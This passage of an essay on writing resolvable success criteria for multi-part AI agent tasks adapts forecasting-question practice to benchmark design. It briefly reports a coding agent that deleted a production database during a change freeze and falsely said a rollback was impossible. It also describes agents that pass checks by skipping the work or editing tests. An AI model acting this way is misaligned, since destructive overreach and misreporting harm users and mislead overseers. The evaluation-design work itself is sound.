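# Writing resolvable success criteria for agentic tasks with several parts

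## What makes a success claim resolvable

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works through a task in many steps. It runs commands, edits files or operates web pages, and uses the results to choose what to do next. Success is easy to judge when the task has a single checkable result, such as a sum or a file name. When a task has several parts, the agent can finish some and miss others, and reasonable people often disagree about whether the task is done.

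A success claim is resolvable if people who did not help write it can examine the facts afterwards and agree on whether it is true. The term comes from forecasting, where people give probabilities for future events and an organiser scores the forecasts once the outcome is known. Organisers have therefore spent years working on how to write conditions that strangers will interpret the same way, a problem that agent developers now share. One large difference is that an agent produces the outcome and usually writes the first account of it, whereas a forecaster usually has no influence on the event.

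### The anatomy of a forecasting question

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament in which five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitics. One question, an example in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013.

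That sentence is a headline, the short question that people read and repeat. It gives a place, a year and a threshold, but it leaves open whether a collision between two fishing boats is violent, whether a sailor who dies of wounds in January 2014 counts, and whose report of a death suffices. The resolution criteria, which are the written conditions for deciding afterward whether the event happened, have to settle these points.

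According to the *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a large forecasting website, question writers should define their terms even at the risk of pedantry, name an authoritative source that will still exist when the question resolves, and add a fallback in case it doesn't. The more tedious details can go in the fine print, which keeps the main text readable and still counts as part of the criteria. Metaculus treats background information as context for forecasters, and the criteria take precedence where the two conflict.

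Anyone writing a Metaculus question must state in the text which period it covers. Each question also has a resolution date in a separate field, but Metaculus describes that date as often just a guess and not binding. A question also needs a resolver, the person, body or program that applies the criteria and declares the result. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve public questions, though they appoint a council for a few important ones. The site normally rejects a question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

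A yes-or-no question usually resolves to yes or no, but Metaculus can also resolve it as "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, or "annulled" if the facts are clear but the question rested on an assumption that failed. Neither outcome is scored, and both can be called annulment.

A headline can mislead even when the criteria are sound. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose Good Judgment Project won the IARPA tournament, described an example in *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015). One question asked whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium in the remains of Yasser Arafat. Despite the criteria, some forecasters with strong views read this as asking whether Israel had killed Arafat, and answered no. The best forecasters noticed that polonium could have got there in several ways and gave higher probabilities. The investigators did find evidence of it.

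Misreadings also distort the scores. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and a 70% forecast of something that happens scores 0.09. (The IARPA tournament used the original version, which adds the squared gaps for both answers and so doubles the figure.) Tetlock explained that this rule gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they actually believe. That incentive depends on everyone knowing in advance how the result will be determined. If the criteria allow two readings, a forecaster has to predict which one the resolver will use as well as whether the event will happen. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract because when two careful readers reach different but reasonable interpretations, one of them is likely to get a poor score through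 no fault of their own, and the pooled forecast mixes answers to two questions.

### The clairvoyant test

In 1988 the decision analyst Ronald Howard proposed checking for this kind of vagueness by imagining a clairvoyant with access to all future newspapers and instrument readings. An event is well defined if the clairvoyant could say whether it occurred without first asking what the question means. Howard later specified that the clairvoyant has perfect knowledge but no judgment. The lack of judgment matters most, because someone who knows the position of every soldier still cannot say whether two countries are "at war" until someone defines war.

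Metaculus cites the war question as a failure, along with the question of whether the United States will decline as a world power. It suggests replacing the second with several narrower questions. Will the country lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP ranking before 2050? Will the dollar lose its position as the leading reserve currency? Will public debt rise above 200% of GDP? A clairvoyant could answer each of these with very little help.

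This repair involves what Tetlock described as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that anyone can resolve tend to concern small things, while policymakers care about large ones, such as the stability of the eurozone. Tetlock proposed building clusters of resolvable questions, each of which shifts the balance on the large question a little. At the same meeting, the political scientist Margaret Levi objected that a handful of separate clashes and purchases might not mean that China had become more aggressive. Tetlock agreed that they might not, but defended the cluster as a way to sway a debate. Levi's objection seems right for agent scores too, since an agent may pass a list of checks without producing what the user wanted.

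"Did the agent migrate the database successfully?" fails the test in the same way as the question about war. A clairvoyant who knew every row in the new database and every second of outage would still have to ask how much outage a successful migration can include. But a question can pass the test and still be impossible for an ordinary resolver to answer. For example, a clairvoyant would know how many people died in a clash that both navies deny, but an ordinary resolver would not. The criteria therefore need both a clear meaning and a named source of evidence that the resolver can reach.

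### The anatomy of an agent task

Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare agents, package a task much as a platform packages a question. In *SkillsBench* (2026), each task has an instruction, an environment with the necessary data files, a reference solution that shows the task is possible, and a verifier made of test scripts. *OmniStepBench* (2026) also lists the available tools and a time limit, and its contract specifies the required outputs as a set of file paths, each with its own yes-or-no validity check.

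Other terms come from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A trial, or run, is one attempt at a task. A grader scores some aspect of the run. It may be a script, a human expert, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that decides whether the work meets a rubric. A rubric lists the conditions the work should meet, usually with points.

| Forecasting question | Agent task |
|---|---|
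| Headline | The goal in one line, such as "migrate the database" |
| Resolution criteria and fine print | Rubric or tests, with the constraints in the instruction |
| Source | Final state of the environment |
| Deadline | Limit on time or steps |
| Resolver | Grader |
| Yes, no or annulled | Pass, fail or invalid run |
| No counterpart | The agent's own report |

The last row causes a good deal of trouble because an agent normally ends a run with a message about what it has done, and that message is easy to mistake for the result. In Anthropic's example, a travel agent program may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Reports can also be too pessimistic. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes how, in July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's production database during a declared freeze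 on changes, then told the customer that a rollback was impossible. The platform's rollback did restore the data, but only trying it could show that it worked.

A grader's verdict is better evidence of success than the agent's report, but it can still be wrong. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) use "outcome validity" to mean that a positive verdict indicates success. They found it lacking in seven of the ten benchmarks they assessed. In SWE-bench Verified, for instance, where agents repair reported software faults, a patch can pass every test and leave the fault in place because the tests miss an important edge case.

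The instruction and the grader also have to match, just as a headline has to match its criteria. Anthropic describes an audit of the benchmark Terminal-Bench that found an instruction asking for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked in one particular place, so a competent agent could fail. The opposite fault occurs when the instruction demands a certain method and the grader checks only the finished product. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) says the check should cover exactly what the task statement declares. Anthropic's practical version is that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict. This is weaker than the clairvoyant test, since two experts may share an unwritten assumption, but a team can actually carry it out.

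### Parts, full passes and partial credit

A part is one condition that a run can pass or fail on its own. Benchmark authors also call it a checkpoint, a subtask or a criterion. A compound criterion is a single scored item with two or more parts, such as "the agent copied the records and kept the website online".

The two basic ways to combine parts are conjunction, which requires every part to pass, and disjunction, which requires at least one to pass. "Inform the customer by email and by telephone" is a conjunction, and replacing "and" with "or" makes it a disjunction. If *x*ᵢ is 1 when part *i* passes and 0 when it fails, the conjunction is the product *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ, which is 0 if any part fails. *OmniStepBench* defines complete satisfaction of its output contract by such a product, so the contract is not completely satisfied if even one file is missing. The disjunction is 1 −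 (1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂)…(1 − *x*ₙ), which is 0 only if every part fails.

A full pass is a run in which every required part passes. Partial credit is a score between 0 and 1 that rises with the weighted share of parts passed. With equal weights, it is the number of parts passed divided by the total number of parts. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of website tasks, reports this score beside its success rate but counts a task as a success only when the score is exactly 1.

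Partial credit is useful because it separates failures that a pass-or-fail score lumps together. Anthropic points out that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer, but cannot process the refund, is clearly better than one that fails at the first step. A developer trying to improve the agent needs to see that difference, but the customer gets no refund in either case.

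*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) shows how much an agent's completion rate and partial-credit score can differ on the same runs. The benchmark, by XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 long computer tasks with an average of about 27 checkpoints each. The best agent configuration tested for its June 2026 release completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% in partial credit.

### A migration in four parts

An invented example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. All its figures are invented too. A booking service keeps its customers' reservations in an old database, and an agent must move the records to a new one. The team running the service writes down four parts:

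1. The agent copies every record, and the checksums of the old and new data are equal. (A checksum is a short value computed from data, which almost always changes if the data change.)
2. The service's existing tests pass.
3. The service is down for less than five minutes.
4. A rollback script, which undoes the migration, restores the old state in a trial.

The list needs all four parts because some are easy to pass for the wrong reason. An agent that did nothing would presumably pass the second and third, since the old service already works and would never go down. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to move whole software projects to a different language, framework, platform or build system. In 30 of 520 runs, the agent preserved the software's behaviour by skipping the migration, so the graders check separately that the migration took place.

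Near misses were much more common. Of the 340 runs that passed this check, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed behaviour tests, but only 26% passed all of them. Hong and colleagues give no credit to runs that failed any test because, they argue, a library that fails once in a thousand calls cannot simply replace the original, though another user might consider 99% a very good start.

In the invented example, the team runs the agent 100 times, each time from a fresh copy of the old service, and counts how often each part passes.

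| Part | Runs that pass it |
|---|---|
| Records copied, checksums equal | 90 |
| Existing tests pass | 85 |
| Downtime under five minutes | 80 |
| Rollback works in a trial | 60 |

The team also counts how many parts each run passes.

| Parts passed | Runs |
|---|---|
| All four | 45 |
| Three | 30 |
| Two | 20 |
| One | 5 |

Both tables contain 315 passes out of 400. Neither shows which parts failed together, so a run that lost records and a run that only lacked a working rollback could both appear in the row for three parts.

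The team defined each part in advance but never wrote down how the parts combine, so the agent's success rate depends on which scoring rule is used. Counting only full passes gives 45%, counting every run with at least three parts gives 75%, and averaging partial credit with equal weights gives 79%.

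## Writing each condition so that strangers judge it alike

Even with the migration team's four seemingly clear parts, two engineers could disagree about whether a run passed. For example, only one of them might count a minute of very slow responses as downtime. Forecasting platforms try to prevent such disagreements with drafting rules, which they often illustrate with questions that went wrong. Metaculus has a guide for question writers and a short checklist for the moderators who approve questions. Nearly all of the rules on resolution in both also apply to agent tasks.

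### Dates, cutoffs and sources

Metaculus asks for dates in full, with a time zone wherever the hour matters. Someone who reads "in the next 100 years" ten years after it was written has to work out when the hundred years began. Relative dates cause problems much sooner in agent tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the 361 tasks of OSWorld, the predecessor of OSWorld 2.0. One of them was to find the cheapest New York hotel for two adults "next weekend". Two agents tested a month apart would be attempting different tasks. An agent task should name the dates or set the clock on the agent's machine to a fixed date.

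Numbers need a unit, a baseline and a rule for values exactly on the boundary. In *Systematizing Epistemics*, an essay on how to resolve forecasts, David Manheim notes that "higher" is less clear than "above the current value" with the date and value filled in. For prices ten or more years ahead, Metaculus generally prefers inflation-adjusted figures.

In agentic tasks, the exact pass threshold often causes problems. Anthropic reports that METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found tasks in its own benchmark whose instructions were to reach a stated score, while the grader required a higher one. Models that followed the instructions were marked below models that ignored them. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, a grader rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…, one of several faults in the test. After researchers fixed these faults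 and gave Claude Opus 4.5 a less restrictive setup, its score rose from 42% to 95%. A numerical condition should therefore specify whether equality counts and how much rounding the grader will accept.

When a question names a source, its writer also has to decide whether it is about what the source reports or about what is true. "When will the World Health Organization announce that the pandemic has ended?" is about the organisation's behaviour. "Will 2021 be the hottest year on record according to NASA?" is about the temperature, and NASA is a convenient place to look it up. Metaculus assumes that a question is about the truth unless the author stresses otherwise, and its checklist includes naming a fallback source for questions about the truth.

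*Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a market on the betting exchange Tradesports, where the choice of source decided the result. Traders bet on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which refused to discuss the matter, so Tradesports settled the market as no. Gil, who recalls the case, doesn't think the writers made an obvious mistake, since the department's reports normally follow launches closely. Still, accepting a second source might have led to the right result.

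In an agent task, the test suite is a source of evidence about whether the software works. "The existing tests pass" is quick to judge. "The service works as before" takes longer to judge and leaves more room for dispute, but it lets a grader fail a run in which every test passes and no customer can log in. Either condition needs a fallback in case it can't be checked as planned. In OSWorld's hotel task, the checker looks for elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's pages, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible to pass. According to Epoch AI, about 10% of OSWorld's tasks depend on live data from the internet. A saved copy of the pages would remove that dependence.

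Agents can also change the source, which forecasters can rarely do. Gil mentions a market on how often the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in one week, where someone tried to influence the count by tipping him a couple of hundred dollars during a live stream and offering more. An agent with permission to edit the test files has much more control over the result than that, so the team should make sure the agent can't change the source.

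### Words, links and headlines

Metaculus advises against questions that depend on someone saying particular words. Its example of a poor question is when the losing candidate in the 2020 US presidential election will concede. A politician under pressure to say something tends to choose vague or softened words, and forecasters then argue about whether those words count. Metaculus makes an exception for formal or well-defined terms.

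Even a single ordinary word can cause an argument. Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Markets Face a Growing Problem With Language Rules* (2026) describes a market on Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The contract was on whether the announcer of an American football game would say "turf". The announcer said that a player "turfs him", and the odds on yes jumped from 25%. The answer depended on whether the verb "turfs" counts as the same word as the noun "turf", which has nothing to do with football.

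An agent can easily write "migration complete" when the migration isn't complete, so a grader should not search the final message for such a phrase. The exception for formal terms is still useful. In a sample evaluation of a customer-support agent, Anthropic has the grader check that the refund's status in the system is "processed", a term with a fixed meaning in the system's records.

Metaculus discourages borrowing criteria by link, even though it keeps a question short, because every term matters and a link makes them easy to skip. Copying the full text is better, since readers then review the terms again and may spot an ambiguity. In agentic tasks, phrases such as "to our usual standard" or "as in the last task" cause the same problem. Borrowed criteria can also change. OSWorld's maintainers rewrote most of its task instructions in July 2025 and had changed about another 10% by the time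 of Epoch AI's review, so "Scores at least 60% on OSWorld" has no fixed meaning unless the writer specifies a version.

The headline should cover exactly what the criteria cover. Metaculus calls this more of an art than a science, and suggests removing any complicating detail that doesn't make the question more insightful. For an agent task, the one-line goal should not describe a service as "production-ready" if the grader only runs the tests.

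### The student-debt market

The risk of a mismatched headline became clear on Kalshi in 2022. That February, Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2022) informed the US derivatives regulator of a new contract titled "Will student debt be forgiven?" The criteria took up several pages, mostly defining "broad-based" forgiveness. The maximum benefit had to be at least $5,000. The criteria allowed twelve restrictions, such as an income limit or the exclusion of graduate students, and any other restriction would disqualify the measure. Kalshi listed examples that would qualify and examples that would not, and cited actual bills in Congress.

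The criteria also required the forgiveness to come through a law or an executive order. The payout rule and the definition of the contract's subject both stated this condition plainly, but the title and the filing's own summary left it out. According to the summary, a yes meant that broad-based forgiveness "has been enacted".

On August 24, 2022, the President announced a forgiveness plan. Kalshi then e-mailed its traders that forgiveness by other means, such as a presidential memo or a rule from the Department of Education, would not count. In that case the market would stay open until January 2023 and resolve to no. The company apologised for the confusion and said it was taking steps to prevent such problems in political markets.

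The drafters had prepared thoroughly for a dispute about how many borrowers would benefit, but the actual dispute was about the legal instrument. A longer title, such as "Will a law or executive order forgive student debt?", would have helped, but more definitions of "broad-based" would not. The title's verb was also vague, since debt can be "forgiven" when a president announces the measure, when it takes legal effect or when a borrower's balance falls.

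A similar dispute followed in 2026, over a Kalshi market on Iran's leader Ali Khamenei. The rules said that if a leader left office solely through death, the contract would settle at the last price before the death, but many traders had expected a yes if he died. According to The Defiant's *Kalshi Faces Backlash Over Khamenei Market Resolution*, Kalshi settled at 39.5%, while its competitor Polymarket resolved a similar market to yes. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* adds that Kalshi's chief executive insisted the exception had always been in the posted rules, and that the company reimbursed fees and net losses. Evidently, posting a rule doesn't prevent disputes when the headline suggests a different outcome.

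### Five ways a specification fails

Drafting rules are easier to apply when the faults they prevent have names. Parallel's *Best practices for question writing*, which accompanies a dictionary of AI terms by Lagerros and Goldhaber (2019), has a useful list of these faults. The list was written for technical forecasting questions, but OSWorld contains an example of nearly every fault on it.

A term is **ambiguous** if it has more than one reasonable meaning. For example, people wagered more than $47.3 million on a Kalshi market about who would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl (Fortune, 2026). The rapper Cardi B danced during the halftime show, but it was unclear whether she sang. Kalshi could not decide whether this was a "performance", so it settled at the last price before it had paused trading, 26 cents for yes and 74 cents for no.

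One OSWorld task tells the agent to "align the first textbox" on a slide to the right. The two Epoch AI reviewers disagreed about whether this meant moving the box or the text inside it. On some slides the first box belonged to a group, so it was unclear whether the instruction covered the whole group. The checker required the text to be aligned in the top box only. An agent that guessed differently would fail even if it knew the program perfectly.

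**Underspecification** means that the criteria don't cover a case that could easily arise. Parallel gives the example of a question that resolves to yes if a journal article finds commercial speech recognition better than human listeners. The question doesn't specify how to resolve if the article finds it better in a few domains and worse in most. In one OSWorld task, the agent must find hire cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month. The instructions give no time of day, but the checker requires noon on both days.

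**Spurious resolution** happens when an event satisfies a condition's wording but not its purpose. If the US government nationalised Ford to control car production, and Ford had a research division for self-driving cars, "an AI lab has been nationalized" might be technically true. In another OSWorld task, a user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The sheet starts at 260%, and the checker accepts any lower figure, even 10%, which is too small to read.

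A **trivial pathway** is subtler, because the result may be entirely correct but depend on something other than what the question was meant to measure. Parallel's example asks when a program without hardcoded knowledge will play the video game Angry Birds better than any human. So few people were working on the problem that the answer depended mainly on whether a competent team would try. Similarly, people tend to read an OSWorld score as a measure of how well an agent can navigate a screen by clicking. Yet Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks need only typed commands, and that in another 30% scripts can replace much of the clicking. This matters to a researcher comparing two agents' ability to use a screen, but not to a user who just wants a finished spreadsheet.

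**Badly set parameters** make the answer obvious in advance or make it depend on an irrelevant extreme. Asking whether global investment in AI research will stay below $100 trillion in a given year is pointless because the answer is obvious. The date when machines can do 100% of jobs may depend on one eccentric occupation, and so be very different from the date for 99.999%. For agents, Anthropic says that a task that fails in all of 100 attempts is probably broken, and that a set of tasks an agent always passes cannot show further improvement.

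A team with a real database should set the threshold at the point where an outage starts to do harm, even if every agent passes or none does. This differs from forecasting, where question writers pick the threshold that leaves the most uncertainty because forecasts are most informative there.

### Detailed rules or stated intent

It may be better to state what a question is for and let a judge apply that purpose than to add more rules like Kalshi's pages of definitions. In *Systematizing Epistemics*, Manheim compares the two approaches with two traditions in accounting. American standards rely more on detailed rules, which accountants learn to get around until someone adds another rule. International standards rely more on principles, such as consistency and good faith. Under those principles, a company that ends its financial year on December 18 to leave out a large loss on December 23 has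 clearly done wrong, even if no rule mentions the date.

Manheim thinks rules are useful because they limit the discretion of people whom others don't trust and let everyone predict the decision. A speed limit does both better than a ban on "unsafe" driving. But the written question can miss what the people using the forecast want to know. A question meant to forecast COVID-19 cases in early 2020 could end up forecasting how fast governments rolled out tests. A question can also miss because it is too precise. Whether one particular firearms bill gets 51 votes in the US Senate is easy to settle, but the answer misleads if the same measure passes as part of another bill.

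The best argument for following intent is that nobody can foresee every case. If a data source shuts down and recommends a successor, following the stated purpose gives a sensible answer, while following the text gives an outdated number or none. Manheim also warns that detailed rules can create a false sense of predictability, and the student-debt market seems to support this.

A reader who replied to the essay made the best argument for rules. Leaving details to later judgement is hard once a question involves people outside a small, like-minded group, because they won't all agree on the intent. This reader's confidence in Polymarket had dropped sharply when, as they saw it, the platform changed the criteria of a market on a US election. Gil explains that an unpredictable judge also forces forecasters to predict the judge instead of the event, and that some will stay away for fear that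 the judge is corrupt. These problems mostly disappear when the intent is obvious and people trust the judge.

Manheim replied with the narrower position that intent should be used to choose between readings when the wording is ambiguous, but not to change the result when the wording is clear. The reader objected that what is clear to one person is unclear to another, and gave the example of a question whose wording seemed unambiguous to its author and the reader but not to another forecaster.

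That objection is serious, but Anthropic's check with two experts helps. If their verdicts differ, the wording is ambiguous, even if it seems obvious to each of them. Someone then has to apply the intent behind it, and *Systematizing Epistemics* recommends choosing in advance who that will be. That person may still be unsure. Gil describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish of cultured meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. One restaurant that might have counted was a company's test kitchen, which at first gave the food away. The two sides appointed an arbiter, who was still unsure of the decision after making it.

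The case for rules is stronger for agent tasks than for forecasting questions, because a team may grade hundreds of runs and compare several agents. A judge who reads the purpose generously in some runs and strictly in others would spoil the comparison. Agents also find readings that nobody expected, and sometimes these are improvements. Anthropic mentions a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, yet Anthropic judged its solution better for the user. The airline might have disagreed, so a judge who appeals to intent needs to know whose intent counts. A short statement of purpose beside the criteria can specify this.

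### Rewriting the migration request

Suppose the booking team first wrote the task as "migrate the database safely and document it". An experienced colleague might know what this meant, but a stranger could not grade it. The team asks what each word was meant to achieve and replaces it with something a grader can observe.

| Words in the request | Why they had to go | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "migrate" | It could mean copying the records, switching the service over, or both | Every record copied, checksums equal |
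| "safely" | It has no cutoff or source, and it covers two separate worries: broken features and a long outage | Existing tests pass; downtime under five minutes |
| "document it" | A text of any length or quality would satisfy it, even one with wrong instructions | A rollback script that works in a trial |

The last replacement changes the request the most. When asked, the team says it wanted documentation so that the engineer on duty could undo the migration at night. A script that restores the old state does this better than a page of instructions, and a grader can run it. If the team also wanted an explanation for future staff, the request would need a fifth part. Since it doesn't, "document" must also be cut from the headline, which now reads: "Move the reservations to the new database with under five minutes of downtime and a working rollback."

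The four parts still need fine print that applies the drafting rules:

1. **Records.** "New database" means the one on the new server, with the service reading from it when the run ends. Without this definition, an agent could copy everything and leave the service on the old database. The team's own script computes both checksums. If the script crashes, the team compares the records row by row.
2. **Tests.** The grader uses the version of the tests that the team saved before the run, in a place where the agent cannot edit them.
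3. **Downtime.** A monitor on a separate machine requests the booking page every second. Each second without a valid page counts, the seconds add up over the whole run, and a total of exactly 300 fails. If the monitor's log is missing, the server's log decides.
4. **Rollback.** The team runs the script once on a copy of the migrated service. The restored data must have the same checksum as the data had before the run.

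To state the purpose, the team adds one sentence saying that customers should be able to keep booking and that the team should be able to go back. The team's lead engineer, who is the named resolver, may consult this sentence only where a condition's wording leaves real doubt.

That restriction can let a run pass when it plainly fails to meet the purpose. If the booking page loads every second but every attempt to book fails for ten minutes, the run still passes the third part, which counts only seconds without a valid page. Under Manheim's narrower position, the pass stands. The team can require a test booking in its next batch of runs, but it should not change the condition for runs already under way. Metaculus likewise strongly discourages editing a question after it opens, because people have already made forecasts that rely on the old wording.

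## Deciding which conditions to split and which to keep together

The booking team's four conditions are now clear enough for a stranger to judge, but the one about records still contains two requirements. The agent must copy every record, and the service must be reading from the new database when the run ends. Wording a requirement clearly doesn't settle whether it should have its own line. The team can't see what went wrong if it uses too few lines, but it may give credit for pieces that are useless by themselves if it uses too many.

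### A procedure for splitting

Suppose an online shop gives an agent this request: "Refund the customer by card or store credit and email a confirmation, unless the parcel has already shipped." A writer can split it into separate items in four steps.

1. Mark every "and", "or" and "unless", then look for requirements that nobody wrote down.
2. Write each requirement as an item that can fail on its own.
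3. Record how the items combine.
4. Add an item for anything that must hold jointly.

Words such as "with", "without" and "while" often join conditions as "and" does, so the writer should mark those too. The writer also has to decide what "or" means in the shop's request. The shop wants exactly one refund, but if "or" is a plain disjunction, an agent that refunded the customer twice, once by each method, would pass. "Unless" is harder to interpret. It could mean that the agent must not refund a parcel that has shipped, that it may choose whether to, or that such a run doesn't count. This shop means that the agent must not. The shop also requires, without saying so, that the refund equal the price paid and that the agent leave other customers' orders alone.

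The writer checks that an item can fail on its own by describing a run that fails it and passes all the others. An agent that pays the refund but never sends the email fails only the email item, so that item belongs on its own line. If no such run is possible, the item repeats another one or follows from it. For example, "The agent opens the customer's order" follows from the refund item, because an agent can hardly refund an order without opening it.

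For the third step, a small table is often easier to read than a formula:

| Has the parcel shipped? | All of these must hold |
|---|---|
| No | Exactly one refund, by card or store credit; refund equals the price paid; confirmation email sent; other orders unchanged |
| Yes | No refund; other orders unchanged |

Setting out the two cases also reveals a gap. Nobody has decided whether the agent should write to a customer whose parcel has shipped.

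The last step catches faults that no single item checks for. An agent could refund the correct $50 and then send an email confirming $40. The refund and the email would each pass, even though the customer was told the wrong amount. Catching this fault requires another item, which checks that the email and the payment record show the same amount.

The same steps work on the migration. The condition "the agent copies every record, and the checksums of the old and new data are equal" is one requirement despite the "and", because the grader compares checksums only to find out whether the copy is complete. Switching the service to the new database is a separate requirement, since an agent can copy every record and still fail to make the switch. The team nevertheless keeps the switch in the first part with the copy, because a copy that nobody uses is worth nothing to the team, and asks the grader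 to note which of the two failed.

The team also writes down that a migration succeeds only if all four parts pass in the same run. Specifying the same run matters because, with separate pass rates of 90%, 85%, 80% and 60%, anywhere from 15% to 60% of runs could pass all four parts.

### When the combination is the point

Splitting is a mistake if people then treat the separate conditions as a substitute for the whole task. They are most tempted to do this when each condition is easy to meet alone but hard to meet along with the others. An agent can easily copy the records if it is allowed to shut the service down for an hour, or keep the service up if it never touches the data. The booking team would learn very little from passes in two separate runs about whether an agent can do both at once.

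Trade-offs between quality and cost work the same way. A company might want a model that reads invoices with at least 95% accuracy for less than a dollar each. One setting might reach 95% accuracy at five dollars per invoice and another might stay under a dollar with 80% accuracy, and the company could use neither.

It is usually best to split the parts and also keep their combination as a separate item. The separate parts are for the developer's use, but the headline result should be based on the combined item. Merging parts completely makes sense only when passing one is worthless without passing the other, as with the unused copy.

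However, a joint item is at least as hard to meet as its hardest part, which may be the part people care about least. A long-running Metaculus question about AI has this problem.

### Four tests for one AI system

The question asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will become publicly known. The criteria require a single system that can do four things:

1. It reliably passes a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. (In a Turing test, judges chat with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a contest of this kind.)
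2. It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the Winogrande data set. These are sentences in which only common sense shows what a word like "it" refers to.
3. It reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
4. It learns the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

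The system must also be "unified", meaning integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe its progress in the game. The writers wanted to exclude a set of specialised programs packaged as one.

By 2025, different systems had passed, or come close to passing, each of these tests. Google's ST-MoE scored about 96% on Winogrande in 2022, after training on examples of the task. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics in 2023, when about 600 would have been enough. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California San Diego, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. Go-Explore, a program by researchers at Uber, completed the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* in 2018, although it needed far more than 100 hours of play.

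Even if all four had passed cleanly, the question would not resolve, because it requires one system to pass every test. These results show at most that, for each test, some system can pass it. Go-Explore could not read an exam paper, and ST-MoE could not play a game. The joint requirement is reasonable here, because the idea of general AI is that one system can do many different things.

The word "unified" doesn't quite guarantee this. Critics have pointed out that a developer could train an existing language model on exam problems, Winograd sentences and the game, producing a single network that could explain its answers but might be no better than before at anything else.

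Some of the four tests are also compound. Systems that prove long-standing conjectures can presumably pass the school mathematics exam in the third test, but a developer that trains on much of the internet may be unable to show that the data included fewer than ten SAT papers. The test could stay unconfirmed long after the ability exists. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) rates the Turing test the hardest of the four because it alone is adversarial, with judges who try to expose the machine. A judge might do this just by asking how to make a chemical weapon, since most commercial models refuse to answer, but the refusal would reflect a company's policy and show very little about intelligence.

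Traders noticed these difficulties in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on Manifold, where people bet with play money. When it opened, the pooled Metaculus forecast for this milestone was October 18, 2025. In March 2025 the market's probability was 29%, and one trader bet "no", citing *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement of a unified system. The market's rules also added a requirement, in brackets, that industry experts agree the milestone had been reached. One commenter refused to bet because of that requirement, saying such experts are biased.

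A companion question about a stronger kind of general AI accepts any of three kinds of evidence. It can resolve through a demonstration that one system meets all the criteria, a confident and credible statement by the developers, or a vote by the question's author and two experts, whichever comes first. A company's announcement could therefore resolve the question even if nobody had run the demanding tests it sets out.

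Asking five separate questions would have prevented most of these arguments. Four would each ask when any system will first pass one of the tests. The SAT question would replace the limit on SAT papers with a requirement that the exam be written after the system's training. The fifth would ask when one model will pass all four tests without retraining between them or help from a program built for one of them. The developer would have to fix the model's version beforehand. Forecasters could then see whether a late date for the joint question reflected doubts about AI or only developers' lack of interest in an old video game.

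### Yang–Mills, where the prize needs two results

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. AI systems produced major results on three of them in the autumn of 2026, and in each case "solved" could mean more than one thing.

Yang–Mills theory describes the fields that carry forces such as the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists have long used its quantum version without a proof that it is mathematically well defined. *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the official problem description by Jaffe and Witten, requires a solution to prove both that the theory exists in four-dimensional space-time and that it has a mass gap. A mass gap means that, for some energy Δ greater than 0, no state of the theory has an energy between 0, the energy of empty space, and Δ.

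In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of existence. The mass gap was still open in late November, and DoNews commented in *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) that OpenAI had answered only half of the problem.

That "and" is easy to see, but another requirement was hidden in the name "Yang–Mills". OpenAI had written the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and given it to a committee of five outside experts, including Jaffe. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported on November 25, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to write stronger tests, which the proof passed. Douglas and colleagues explained that a computer can check whether a formal proof is valid, but the hard question is whether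 the theorem is the one OpenAI announced.

Jaffe and Witten had in fact covered this point. Just before the formal statement, they explained that the theory's operators should correspond to certain expressions in the classical theory, and that its behaviour at short distances should match physicists' predictions. The one-sentence problem that people repeat reduces all this to a name. A split version would have four items:

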